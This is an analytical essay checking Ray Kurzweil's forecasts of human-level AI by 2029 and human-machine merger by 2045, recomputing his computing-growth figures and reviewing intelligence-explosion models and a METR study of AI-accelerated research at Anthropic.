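# Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 and a merger of humans and machines by 2045

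## What was reported, and what Kurzweil has forecast

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and computer scientist known for two forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). He expects AI to reach human level by 2029, a date he first published in 1999. He also expects people to merge with AI around 2045, through devices that would link their brains to computers, a change he calls the singularity. The second forecast doesn't follow from the first, though press reports usually give the two dates together as if it did. Even if computers match people at every kind of mental work by 2029, there may be no useful way to connect a brain to one, or few people may want to. The 2029 date depends mostly on computers and software, while the 2045 date also depends on neuroscience, medicine and engineering at the scale of blood cells.

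### The article and the book

In January 2026, Popular Mechanics ran an article by the freelance writer Darren Orf that put the singularity 19 years away. The Croatian newspaper Glas Slavonije reprinted it in full in November as *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (2026). Orf writes that Kurzweil still expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2029. This is AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. By 2045, Kurzweil expects human intelligence to have grown a millionfold with the help of nanobots, which are hypothetical robots small enough to travel through the finest blood vessels into the brain.

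The quotations come from a TED talk and an interview with the Guardian, both from 2024. Orf also cites the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who both thought some kind of merger inevitable, and reports Kurzweil's hopes for a universal basic income and for medicine that outpaces aging. Orf ends by saying that nothing at present suggests otherwise, which is a strong claim for an article that quotes nobody who disputes either date.

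Orf ties the 2029 forecast to machines capable of a trillion calculations per second. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) estimated that matching all the regions of the brain would take ten quadrillion, ten thousand times Orf's figure. He added that some estimates were a hundred times lower than his, but even those are a hundred times Orf's figure.

The article also reuses older text. A nearly identical English version circulated in the summer of 2024 under the headline *A Scientist Says Humans Will Reach the Singularity Within 21 Years*. By July 2025 the number was 20, in Orf's *A Scientist Says Humans Will Reach the Singularity Within 20 Years* (2025), and that December a blog was still circulating *Scientist Says Humans Will Reach the Singularity Within 20 Years* (2025) with the opening sentences from 2024. The number in the headline drops by one each year because the forecast date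 stays at 2045. The 2026 text also keeps a quotation from the TED talk in which Kurzweil was "sticking with" five years, meaning 2029, so a reader who counts from the date of the article will get 2031.

The book behind the article, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, also predates 2026. Viking published it on 25 June 2024 as the sequel to Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. His next book, a memoir, is due in July 2027.

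Kurzweil's standing as a forecaster owes much to his earlier career as an inventor. BenBella Books, the publisher of the memoir *My Exponential Life*, credits him as principal inventor of the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind, the first modern flatbed scanner and the first synthesizer that could reproduce a grand piano. He has won the National Medal of Technology and a Grammy. He then spent 13 years at Google, first as a director of engineering and later as "principal researcher and AI visionary". The forecasts date back to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and his admirers cite an accuracy rate of 86 percent for them.

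The 2024 book entered the New York Times bestseller list at number four, and reviewers treated it with mockery and unease. *A.I. Will Fix the World. The Catch?*, in DT Next, made fun of the "blood robots" but conceded that the old forecast of an AI able to pass for a person "now may seem conservative". The title of the New Republic's review, *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, gives a similar verdict. The Nautilus reviewer found that his tone and expectations had changed little in twenty years.

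### Two meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" is older than Kurzweil's use of it. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, traces it to discussions between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. Ulam later recalled von Neumann talking about accelerating technology reaching a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen. A machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could then build a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word in the 1980s and 1990s, using it for the moment when intelligences greater than ours begin to set the pace of events and people can no longer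 foresee what comes next.

Good and Vinge describe machines outrunning people, whereas Kurzweil expects people to keep up by merging with them. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he writes that "we will merge with AI" and gain millions of times the computational power that biology gave us, and adds, "This event is what I mean by the Singularity." He explains that the term is a metaphor, borrowed from the mathematics of undefined points and the physics of black holes, and that he does not expect rates of change to become infinite. He uses the metaphor to mean that people with today's brains cannot comprehend what comes after the Singularity. His main difference from Vinge is that he expects people to improve their own minds fast enough to adapt as it happens.

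Kurzweil has not always defined the singularity in the same way. In an early talk, Edge's *The Singularity*, he called it "a merger between human intelligence and machine intelligence". Yet in the questions and answers of 2005, he described the merger, asked himself whether that was the singularity, and replied, "No, that's just the precursor." The singularity would come when machine intelligence was redesigning itself so quickly that people without enhancement could not follow. This definition is much closer to Good's and Vinge's. The 2005 version includes both an intelligence explosion and a merger that lets some people keep up with it, and the 2024 book calls the merger the singularity.

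In 2026 most people who use the word "singularity" mean AI surpassing humans, rather than humans merging with machines. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a podcast that July, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk has made the same argument since January, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, defines the term as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans and does not mention merging. Even the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who has interviewed Kurzweil repeatedly and calls him a mentor, writes in *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* that Kurzweil's singularity of 2045 is the point where AI surpasses all human intelligence combined and starts to improve itself.

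Even if the singularity has arrived in Altman's sense, Kurzweil's 2045 forecast is no closer to being fulfilled, because Altman's singularity doesn't require connecting human brains to machines. An AI far beyond every human expert might exist by 2030, but Kurzweil's forecast would still require nanobots, or something that did the same job, to make that connection.

### What is supposed to happen, and when

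In his 2024 book, Kurzweil places the two dates in a history of the universe divided into six "epochs", each with its own way of processing information. The present is the fourth, in which people build tools that store and process information outside the brain. By 2029, he expects AI to pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. He treats passing the test as the start of the fifth epoch.

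Kurzweil expects the merger to begin in the 2030s. The upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles most perception, language and reasoning, would connect to computers in the cloud, adding layers of artificial neurons. By then, he writes, the nonbiological part of a person's mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. He forecasts that minds will have expanded "many millions-fold" by 2045. In the sixth epoch, which has no date in this outline, intelligence would spread into the universe and turn ordinary matter into computing material.

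So the book has three milestones, and the middle one, connecting the brain to the cloud in the 2030s, gets the least attention. The 2045 date depends on it, because without that connection the brain could not expand afterward.

### What has changed since 1999

Kurzweil has kept the 2029 date for a quarter of a century. Most experts thought it absurdly early, until a number of them quite suddenly began to think it too late. On the radio program Science Friday in June 2024, he said that it would "probably" happen sooner but that he saw no reason to change the forecast. He has, however, changed his account of what he expects to see in 2029.

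Kurzweil's original test for human-level AI was the Turing test, and he still used it in 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode. His 2024 book keeps the test and cites his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, for which the two men wrote rules much harder than the usual ones. But he also argues in the book that a machine able to pass would have to hide most of its abilities, because solving any mathematics problem instantly would reveal to the judge that it was a machine. He reasons that by the time AI can pass, it will already be far beyond the best people in most fields. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage quoted in DT Next's review, he predicts that AI in 2029 will be "better than all humans" in "every skill possessed by any human".

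Kurzweil was more careful in a Guardian interview that same month, as quoted by PC Gamer. He allowed for a few years in which the best people would still lead in a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays or producing deep new philosophical insights. People judging his forecast in 2030 could therefore disagree depending on whether they rely on the sentence in the book or the interview.

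By January 2026 Kurzweil had shifted his emphasis to expertise. On Diamandis's podcast, Moonshots, he defined AGI as expert-level ability in thousands of fields at once and the capacity to combine insights across them. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him setting aside Musk's date of 2026 and expecting people to be convinced somewhat later: "By 2029, I think everyone will accept it."

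This is a harder standard than conversation, and he has not asked for more time to meet it, so it would be unfair to accuse him of lowering the standard. The book had also partly prepared for the change by arguing that a machine at the Turing level would already exceed the experts. But the new standard is harder to judge. The bet with Kapor has written rules, while "thousands of fields" comes without a list of the fields or a pass mark. General acceptance is a matter of opinion, and people may well still disagree in 2029 whatever the machines can do.

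Kurzweil has kept the date of 2045 but given different figures for the gain. In 2005 he wrote that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. In a radio interview with WNYC Studios, he applied the billionfold figure to the combined intelligence of people and machines. In 2025 he told the podcast network TWiT that people would be "a million times smarter". The smaller figure does not necessarily mean he has scaled back his forecast, because the billion refers to the output of a whole civilization, while the million compares a person after the merger with the same person before it.

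| When and where | What 2029 brings | What 2045 brings |
|---|---|---|
| 1999, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | AI passes the Turing test | The date of 2045 came later |
| 2005, *The Singularity Is Near* and Kurzweil's questions and answers | The same test; hardware and software able to recreate human intelligence by the end of the 2020s | Machine intelligence created that year is a billion times all human intelligence of 2005 |
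| 2022, Lex Fridman Podcast | AI passes the Turing test | Human intelligence multiplied "many millions fold" |
| June 2024, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* | AI passes a strict Turing test and exceeds the best people in most fields | Human minds extended "many millions-fold" |
| June 2024, the Guardian interview, quoted in PC Gamer | Human level in most respects, with a few top skills to follow | Intelligence expanded "a millionfold" |
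| January 2026, Moonshots, quoted by TeamDay | Expert level in thousands of fields, and general acceptance that this is AGI | People "at least a thousand times more intelligent", linked to "the next 10 years" |

The last entry in the table differs from the others. TeamDay quotes Kurzweil as telling Diamandis that the next ten years "will get us to my definition of singularity", with everyone at least a thousand times more intelligent. Ten years from January 2026 is 2036, not 2045, and a thousand is far less than a million. In the book, Kurzweil says the computing power that a fixed sum buys doubles about every sixteen months. At that rate, going from a thousandfold to a millionfold increase takes about thirteen years.

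He may have lowered the threshold, brought the date forward, or been speaking loosely. The last seems most likely to me, because a thousandfold gain in the 2030s is almost exactly the book's middle milestone, and he seems to have called it by the name of the final one. According to the same account of the podcast, he kept to 2045. A considered statement in a book should count for more than a remark in conversation, so the forecast to judge is still the millionfold gain by 2045.

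An intermediate date has also slipped, with less notice. In 2005 Kurzweil expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, to mature in the 2020s. In the 2024 book it is still "maturing" in the 2030s, when he expects it to connect people to their machines. He has kept 2045 as the date of the merger, which leaves less time for the steps in between.

The millionfold claim is also hard to test, whichever year it belongs to. Nobody has a scale on which one mind could score a million times higher than another, so 2045 could pass without any agreed way to tell whether the forecast had held. Kurzweil comes closest to giving a unit in the book's introduction, where "millions of times" refers to computational power. Engineers can measure computational power, and he derives both dates from it.

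## Kurzweil's argument from the growth of computing

Kurzweil believes he can predict when computing will reach a given level because its past growth has been so regular. By his figures, the amount of calculation a dollar buys has doubled about every year and a half since 1939, after adjusting for inflation. The curve shows no visible effect from wars, recessions, or several complete changes of technology. He assumes that the doubling will continue, estimates how much calculation a human brain does, and works out the year when that much computing will be cheap.

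Kurzweil's graph shows the price-performance of computing, meaning how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money buys. The odd figure of a trillion calculations per second in Orf's article probably comes from confusing this measure with the speed of the fastest computer.

### How the law of accelerating returns works

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) starts from the fact that engineers use existing computers to design new ones. Better computers run better design software, which helps engineers build even better computers. Kurzweil thinks the same loop drives every information technology, and drove biological evolution before that, but his forecasts for 2029 and 2045 require it to hold only for computing.

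In the essay's small mathematical model of the loop, Kurzweil assumes that the computing power a fixed sum buys is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power available. Computing power therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which means it grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest.

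Success also attracts money. As computers become more useful people spend more on them, so in a fuller version of the model knowledge grows in proportion to computing power multiplied by spending. If spending is growing exponentially too, the doubling time itself shrinks. Kurzweil calls this "double" exponential growth. (The solution he prints for this case contains a slip and gives slower growth than his equations imply, but the curve he fits to the historical data has the right form.)

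Kurzweil expects each technology to follow an S-curve, with slow progress at first, then a steep climb, then a plateau as it nears its physical limits. When one technology stalls, the pressure to find another grows, and the new one starts its own climb. In his talk for Edge, he gives the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers kept shrinking until they couldn't make them any smaller and still hold the vacuum. Transistors, which worked on an entirely different principle, then replaced them. He counts five such technologies since the American census of 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

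Vinge also reasoned from the progress of microchips, but Kurzweil, as Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable*, separates the path of any one technology from the path of the whole succession of technologies. He treats Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors that lets manufacturers fit more of them on a chip, as only the fifth S-curve in that succession. In 2001 he expected it to end by 2019 at the latest and three-dimensional circuits to take over. The end of Moore's law would therefore refute his argument only if its successor took a long time to arrive.

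The best evidence for the law is that nobody was directing the trend. Kurzweil says that he noticed it only around 1980, after it had run for four decades without anyone knowing about it. Engineers working with relays in the 1940s had no industry targets to meet. This counts against the idea that chipmakers doubled their output on schedule because they had all agreed on the schedule, as an IBM research chief quoted in Kurzweil's 2001 essay suspected.

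Kurzweil also answers the objection that nobody can predict inventions. In his questions and answers on his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he compares technology to a gas. Physicists can't predict the path of one molecule, but they can predict the pressure of the whole gas very well. He claims to know only how much computing a dollar will buy, not which company or chip design will win. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a gas contains trillions of trillions of molecules and the history of computing contains only five technologies. The four successful transitions from one technology to the next are encouraging, but they are a small sample from which to predict a fifth.

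### Counting the doublings

If a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it has reached

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

The exponent t/T is the number of doublings. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, twenty by about a million and thirty by about a billion. These three facts are enough to check most of Kurzweil's calculations.

In *The Last 6 Decades of AI*, the TED talk that Orf quotes, Kurzweil (2024) starts the curve in 1939 at 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar and ends it with a new Nvidia chip at half a trillion. He calls this a 75-quadrillion-fold increase. That is about 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every 1.5 years.

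He has not always paired that total with the right end point. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he gives the same 75-quadrillion-fold increase but ends at 135 billion calculations per second, which would make the increase about 19 quadrillion. In Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, he ends at 130 billion and says 20 quadrillion, which is about right. The error hardly matters because a factor of four is two doublings out of 56 and changes the doubling time by less than a month.

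A doubling time of eighteen months is slightly longer than the sixteen months in Kurzweil's 2024 book. He also gives growth figures there for three shorter periods, and converting them all into doubling times shows how the sixteen months arises.

| Period | Growth, according to Kurzweil | Doublings | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 to 2024 | 75 quadrillion | 56 | 18 months |
| 1959 to 2023 | 1.6 trillion | 41 | 19 months |
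| 1969 to 2016 | 2.8 billion | 31 | 18 months |
| 2005 to 2023 | 11,200 | 13.5 | 16 months |

On Kurzweil's figures, the price-performance of computing has doubled about every sixteen months since his 2005 book, slightly faster than the eighteen or nineteen months that fits the longer periods. This is much slower than he forecast. In 2005 he wrote that the power of information technologies was doubling about every year, which meant growth by a factor of "a million in twenty years, and a billion in thirty years". Eighteen yearly doublings would have multiplied price-performance by 262,000. The actual gain of 11,200 times is enormous by the standards of any other industry, but it is less than a twentieth of what yearly doubling would have produced.

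Kurzweil still uses the yearly figure in conversation. He told Science Friday that the cloud gets twice as fast every year for the same money. In an oral history from the Computer History Museum (2013), he expected computers to become a billion times more powerful in 25 years, which requires a doubling every ten months. With a doubling every sixteen months, they would become less than half a million times more powerful over the same period.

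Kurzweil has also changed his description of the curve's shape. In 2001 he plotted 49 machines and found that the line bent upward even on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Before 1950 the doubling time was three years. It had fallen to two by the 1960s and later fell to one. In 2024 he told Science Friday that the graph was "an absolutely straight line", which would mean that the doubling time is constant. This makes little difference to the forecast for 2029 but a very large difference to the one for 2045.

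### From the brain's computing power to 2029

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimates the brain's computing power by multiplying three figures: about 100 billion neurons, about 1,000 connections per neuron, and about 200 calculations per second per connection. The result is 2 × 10¹⁶, or 20 quadrillion, calculations per second. By 2005 he had rounded this down to 10¹⁶, or 10 quadrillion.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) used a different method and got a figure a hundred times lower than Kurzweil's. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he compared the retina, which detects edges and motion, with computer vision programs that do the same job. The programs needed about a billion instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he put it at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Kurzweil counted everything that happens at the connections between neurons,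 while Moravec estimated how much computing an efficient program would need to get the same result. Moravec's approach seems better if the aim is to build AI rather than to copy a brain. But he had to assume that the rest of the brain, which is harder to reproduce in a program, works about as efficiently as the retina.

A hundredfold disagreement amounts to fewer than seven doublings, or about nine years at the book's rate. Kurzweil has always argued that even if he is wrong about the brain by orders of magnitude, the date moves by only a few years. This is a fair defense of his general picture, but it gives less support to the specific date of 2029, since an error of nine years in either direction would put the date anywhere from 2020 to 2038.

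In 2005 Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2010 and the same power to cost about a thousand dollars by 2020. The thousand-dollar mark matters only because it is roughly the price of a personal computer, which would put brain-scale hardware within reach of almost anyone who wants to experiment. A laboratory willing to spend a million dollars would have that hardware ten doublings of computing power per dollar earlier.

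In 2001 Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and he expected the software to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and researchers already had working models of a couple of dozen brain regions. He expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. His 2029 date therefore allows roughly until 2020 for the hardware and most of another decade for the software.

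The allowance for software is the weakest part of Kurzweil's calculation. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the 2005 argument, notes that he shows knowledge of the brain growing fast "in some sense" but never measures that growth in years of progress toward working software. Doubling a scanner's resolution, for example, doesn't double neuroscientists' understanding of the brain.

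The 2024 book gives a different and better argument about where the software comes from. As a high-school student in 1964, Kurzweil visited Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell. Rosenblatt had built the Perceptron, an early neural network, a program made of simple connected units that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of its connections. The Perceptron could recognize printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt told Kurzweil that adding more layers of units would fix this. He hadn't tried it, and he died in 1971. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved in 1969 that a single layer could not solve certain simple problems, and most of the funding for neural networks disappeared.

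Rosenblatt was right about the layers, but networks with many of them needed more computing and data than was available until the 2010s. Between 1969 and 2016, the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew 2.8 billion times, and then the old idea worked. If this history is typical, researchers can use cheap hardware to find out which of their existing ideas were good. On this account, the forecast for 2029 no longer depends on having a complete model of the brain, but on whether more computing can remove the remaining obstacles. One success isn't enough to establish that it can.

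### The trillion calculations per second

Orf's figure of a trillion calculations per second comes from Kurzweil himself. In the TED talk Kurzweil recalls that when he chose the date in 1999, he assumed that his chart would continue and "figured we'd need about a trillion calculations per second". As the speed of a machine, the figure is inconsistent with his other writing. It is far below his estimate for the brain, and in the 2024 book he credits a Google Cloud machine of 2023 with about 26 quintillion operations per second, 26 million times as many.

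Most likely, he was reading from his graph, where every figure is per dollar, and left out "per dollar." A trillion calculations per second for one dollar is 10¹⁵ for a thousand dollars, which is exactly midway between the two estimates for the brain on a logarithmic scale. Orf should have written that Kurzweil tied 2029 to a trillion calculations per second *per dollar*, or to a total of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ for a machine equal to a brain.

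Read this way, Kurzweil's graph implies that a brain's computing power will cost a thousand dollars around 2030, about ten years later than he expected. The Nvidia chip performs half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, so a thousand dollars bought 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2024. That is five times Moravec's estimate for a brain but a twentieth of Kurzweil's 10¹⁶, which he had expected to cost a thousand dollars by 2020. At sixteen months per doubling, the remaining factor of twenty takes almost six years.

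On the higher estimate, the hardware is about ten years late, which leaves none of the time Kurzweil allowed for developing the software. This is less damaging to his forecast than it sounds, because the companies that build AI have budgets in the billions and never had to wait until a thousand-dollar computer was powerful enough. But the delay does mean that if AI reaches human level in 2029, it won't have done so in the way Kurzweil expected when he arrived at that date.

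### How Kurzweil reached 2045 in 2005

For his 2045 forecast, Kurzweil compared the computing that the world buys in a year with the computing done by all human brains together. AI Impacts traces the steps of this argument through his 2005 book, and the multiplication is correct.

Kurzweil estimated that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world would be spending a trillion dollars a year on computing, so it would add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second each year. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each have the same total capacity, so people would be manufacturing the equivalent of the whole human race's brainpower every year. He did not regard that as the singularity, because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, the capacity of the entire species,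 and a trillion dollars would buy 10³⁵, a billion times all human intelligence. He thought this change would be profound enough to call the singularity.

AI Impacts questions the choice of a billion as the threshold, and there is no good reason for it. Machines equal to all of humanity would surely be disruptive in the early 2030s, and nothing in the argument shows that disruption becomes profound at a billionfold. Choosing a thousand or a trillion instead would have moved the date earlier or later. The comparison is also slightly inconsistent because it sets the computing that people buy in one year against the brains that exist at one time, though this matters less if computers wear out after a few years.

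A bigger problem is the speed of growth the derivation needs. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ for the same money takes thirty doublings in the roughly fourteen years between the early 2030s and 2045, or one every five or six months. Kurzweil also gave a higher figure for the early 2030s, a yearly total of 10²⁹ rather than 10²⁶, but starting there still requires a doubling about every eight months. At the yearly doubling he cited in the same year, the billionfold gain would have taken until the 2060s.

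Kurzweil could reach 2045 only because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. His 2001 essay predicted that the computing capacity of a human brain would cost a thousand dollars in 2023 and one cent in 2037, a 100,000-fold drop in price over 14 years. The next drop of that size would take 12 years, bringing the capacity of the whole human race to a thousand dollars in 2049, and the one after that would take 10. Even with this acceleration, the 2049 milestone falls four years after 2045.

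At the growth rate in the 2024 book, a thousand dollars buys 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2024, and that amount doubles every sixteen months, reaching 10²⁶ around 2074. More spending couldn't make up the difference by 2045, because 10³⁵ calculations per second at that year's prices would cost more than ten thousand times the world's annual economic output. Kurzweil's own graph therefore no longer supports his original derivation of 2045. He kept that date although, at least in his description, he gave up the accelerating curve that had produced it.

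### From 2029 to 2045 at the current rate

The 2024 forecast is far easier to meet because it requires a millionfold gain for one person, not a billion times the capacity of all people combined. The calculations below use Kurzweil's growth rates but are not his own. They assume that the 2029 forecast is met and work out how much more computing the same money would buy in 2045.

| Time per doubling | Where the rate comes from | Growth from 2029 to 2045 |
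|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Kurzweil's average since 1939 | 1,600 |
| 16 months | Kurzweil's 2024 book | 4,100 |
| 12 months | Kurzweil's 2005 forecast | 65,500 |
| 10 months | Kurzweil's oral history | 600,000 |

Over sixteen years, a doubling time of 1.4 years, halfway between the long-run rate and the book's, gives a gain of just under 2,800-fold. A millionfold gain in that time needs twenty doublings, or one about every ten months. That is close to the rate Kurzweil had in mind in the oral history, which may be why sixteen years once looked like enough. At the rates he now publishes, cheaper hardware falls short of a millionfold gain by a factor of several hundred.

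He adds gains from software to close the gap. In a talk in Barcelona in March 2025, he said that the overall gain is "hardware times software", since a better program gets the same result from fewer calculations. He also called 2045 a conservative estimate. If hardware contributes a factor of 2,800, programs must become about 360 times more efficient in sixteen years. Their efficiency would have to double about every 23 months, which is not an extraordinary pace.

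People could also spend more. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every 1.4 years from the 2024 figure, a thousand dollars would buy about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second by 2045. Computing equivalent to a million brains would then cost about 600,000 dollars if a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or about 6,000 dollars using Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴. Adding the software gain to the result based on Moravec's estimate would count some of that gain twice, because his estimate already assumes efficient programs.

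So the missing factor doesn't defeat the argument. With moderately better software, a larger budget, or a low estimate of the brain's computing power, a person in 2045 could afford a million times the computing power of a human brain. That much computing power might not make anyone a million times more intelligent. In October 2024, Diamandis, the host of the Moonshots podcast, asked Kurzweil why the singularity should take until 2045 if AI can do everything a person can by 2029. Kurzweil based his answer on his definition of the singularity as a merger, which by this account has to wait for the connection to the brain. He didn't mention the price of computing.

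### What the argument has to assume

The 2029 forecast assumes that price-performance will keep doubling at roughly its historical rate for a few more years. This is the safest of its assumptions, and independent measurements can test it. The forecast also assumes that human-level intelligence requires roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. If it requires more, companies can make up the difference, within limits, by spending more on computing. Most of the risk is in the software. Kurzweil has to assume either that more computing and data will supply what AI still lacks in time or that researchers will find the missing ideas on schedule, and his graph cannot show either.

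For the 2045 forecast to hold, the growth has to last another two decades, almost certainly beyond what shrinking transistors can deliver, and software or spending has to supply the remaining factor of several hundred. Intelligence also has to grow in proportion to computing, which Kurzweil tends to treat as obvious. In the Edge talk he describes the enhanced mind as having a hundred trillion connections "times a million", as though a mind's ability were proportional to its size. On many problems, results don't improve in proportion to computing. For example, a chess program that examines a million times more positions searches further ahead, but nowhere near a million times further.

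Finally, for humans to merge with machines, the extra computing has to become part of a person's mind. Even if a data center had the processing power of a million brains, signals would have to pass between it and the person's brain fast enough, and in enough detail, for the person to think with it. The price of a calculation has fallen for over eighty years without anyone needing to put a device in a healthy brain, so that trend can't be used to estimate how long it will take to build such a connection.

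## The case that superintelligence will come sooner, and without a merger

People who think Kurzweil is now too cautious expect AI to become superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, without being connected to human brains. In their view, AI only has to become good at AI research. Progress would then depend on how many automated researchers a company can run on its chips rather than how many people it can hire. The sixteen years Kurzweil leaves between human-level AI and the singularity could shrink to a few years, or to months.

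### How an intelligence explosion would work

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine before 2000. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

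Vinge also explained why the change might be so fast. Animals adapt to new problems hardly faster than natural selection allows, because they have to test everything in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, which makes them thousands of times faster at many problems. Machines that ran such tests much faster would outpace people by about as much as people outpace animals. They would also work on their own successors, so each step would take less time than the one before.

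Vinge included a merger, in the form of close links between people and computers, among four routes to superhuman intelligence. He thought that amplifying human minds was probably "a much easier road" than pure AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. But so far, AI has advanced much faster than brain interfaces.

Anthropic and OpenAI openly plan to start today's version of the loop, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues point out in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. A company first trains a model that can do the whole job of an AI researcher, from proposing an idea to writing the code and interpreting the experiment. Because a trained model is a file, the company can run as many copies as its chips allow. The copies look for algorithms that get the same ability out of less computing. Once they find one, the same chips can run more copies, or cleverer ones, to look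 for the next improvement. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the simplest model of AI improving itself.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns also describes a feedback loop, since computers help engineers build better computers. But that loop depends on chip factories and human engineers, and adding more of either takes years. The software loop needs neither, so it could run much faster.

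Research also gets harder over time, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The added difficulty may offset or outweigh the extra effort of a growing workforce.

### When the loop speeds up and when it slows down

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) reduce the question to a single number, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort ever put into AI software doubles.

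Suppose AI does all the research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and the first doubling of total research takes a year. If r is 2, software becomes four times as efficient during that year, so the same chips can run four times as many researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but with four times as many researchers it takes only six months, and the one after that takes three.

If r is 0.5, the first year makes software only 1.4 times as efficient. The next 1.4-fold gain takes twice as much work, but the workforce is only 1.4 times as large, so it takes 17 months. The one after that takes two years. AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly, even though machines do all the work.

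In general, each doubling of research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one. At the dividing line, r = 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. This table applies the formula to four values of r.

| r | Length of the fifth doubling of research | Time for all five | Gain in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 years | 11 years | 6 times |
| 1 | 12 months | 5 years | 32 times |
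| 1.2 | 7 months | just under 4 years | 64 times |
| 2 | 3 weeks | just under 2 years | 1,024 times |

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how much human effort went into a type of software with how much more efficient the software became. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite estimates of 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimization) and 1.4 for image recognition. For AI research as a whole, they cite a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers every row of the table. They put the chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50 percent.

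They are more confident of acceleration in slower loops that include hardware. They put the chance at about 75 percent if AI also designs the chips, and at about 90 percent if robots also build them. Higher output can strengthen the loop further by paying for more research. In a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Economists use "singularity" to mean growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. No real economy could grow that way, so the six years are best read as the point where the model stops applying.

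The loop would eventually end, because r falls below 1 as software nears its physical limits. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a probability of about 60 percent that the loop would first compress more than three years of progress at recent rates into less than one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. So although they take the explosion seriously, they think it unlikely that software alone would cover the sixteen years between Kurzweil's two dates in a single year.

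### How much AI research AI already does

The most thorough study of the question comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

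The team measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

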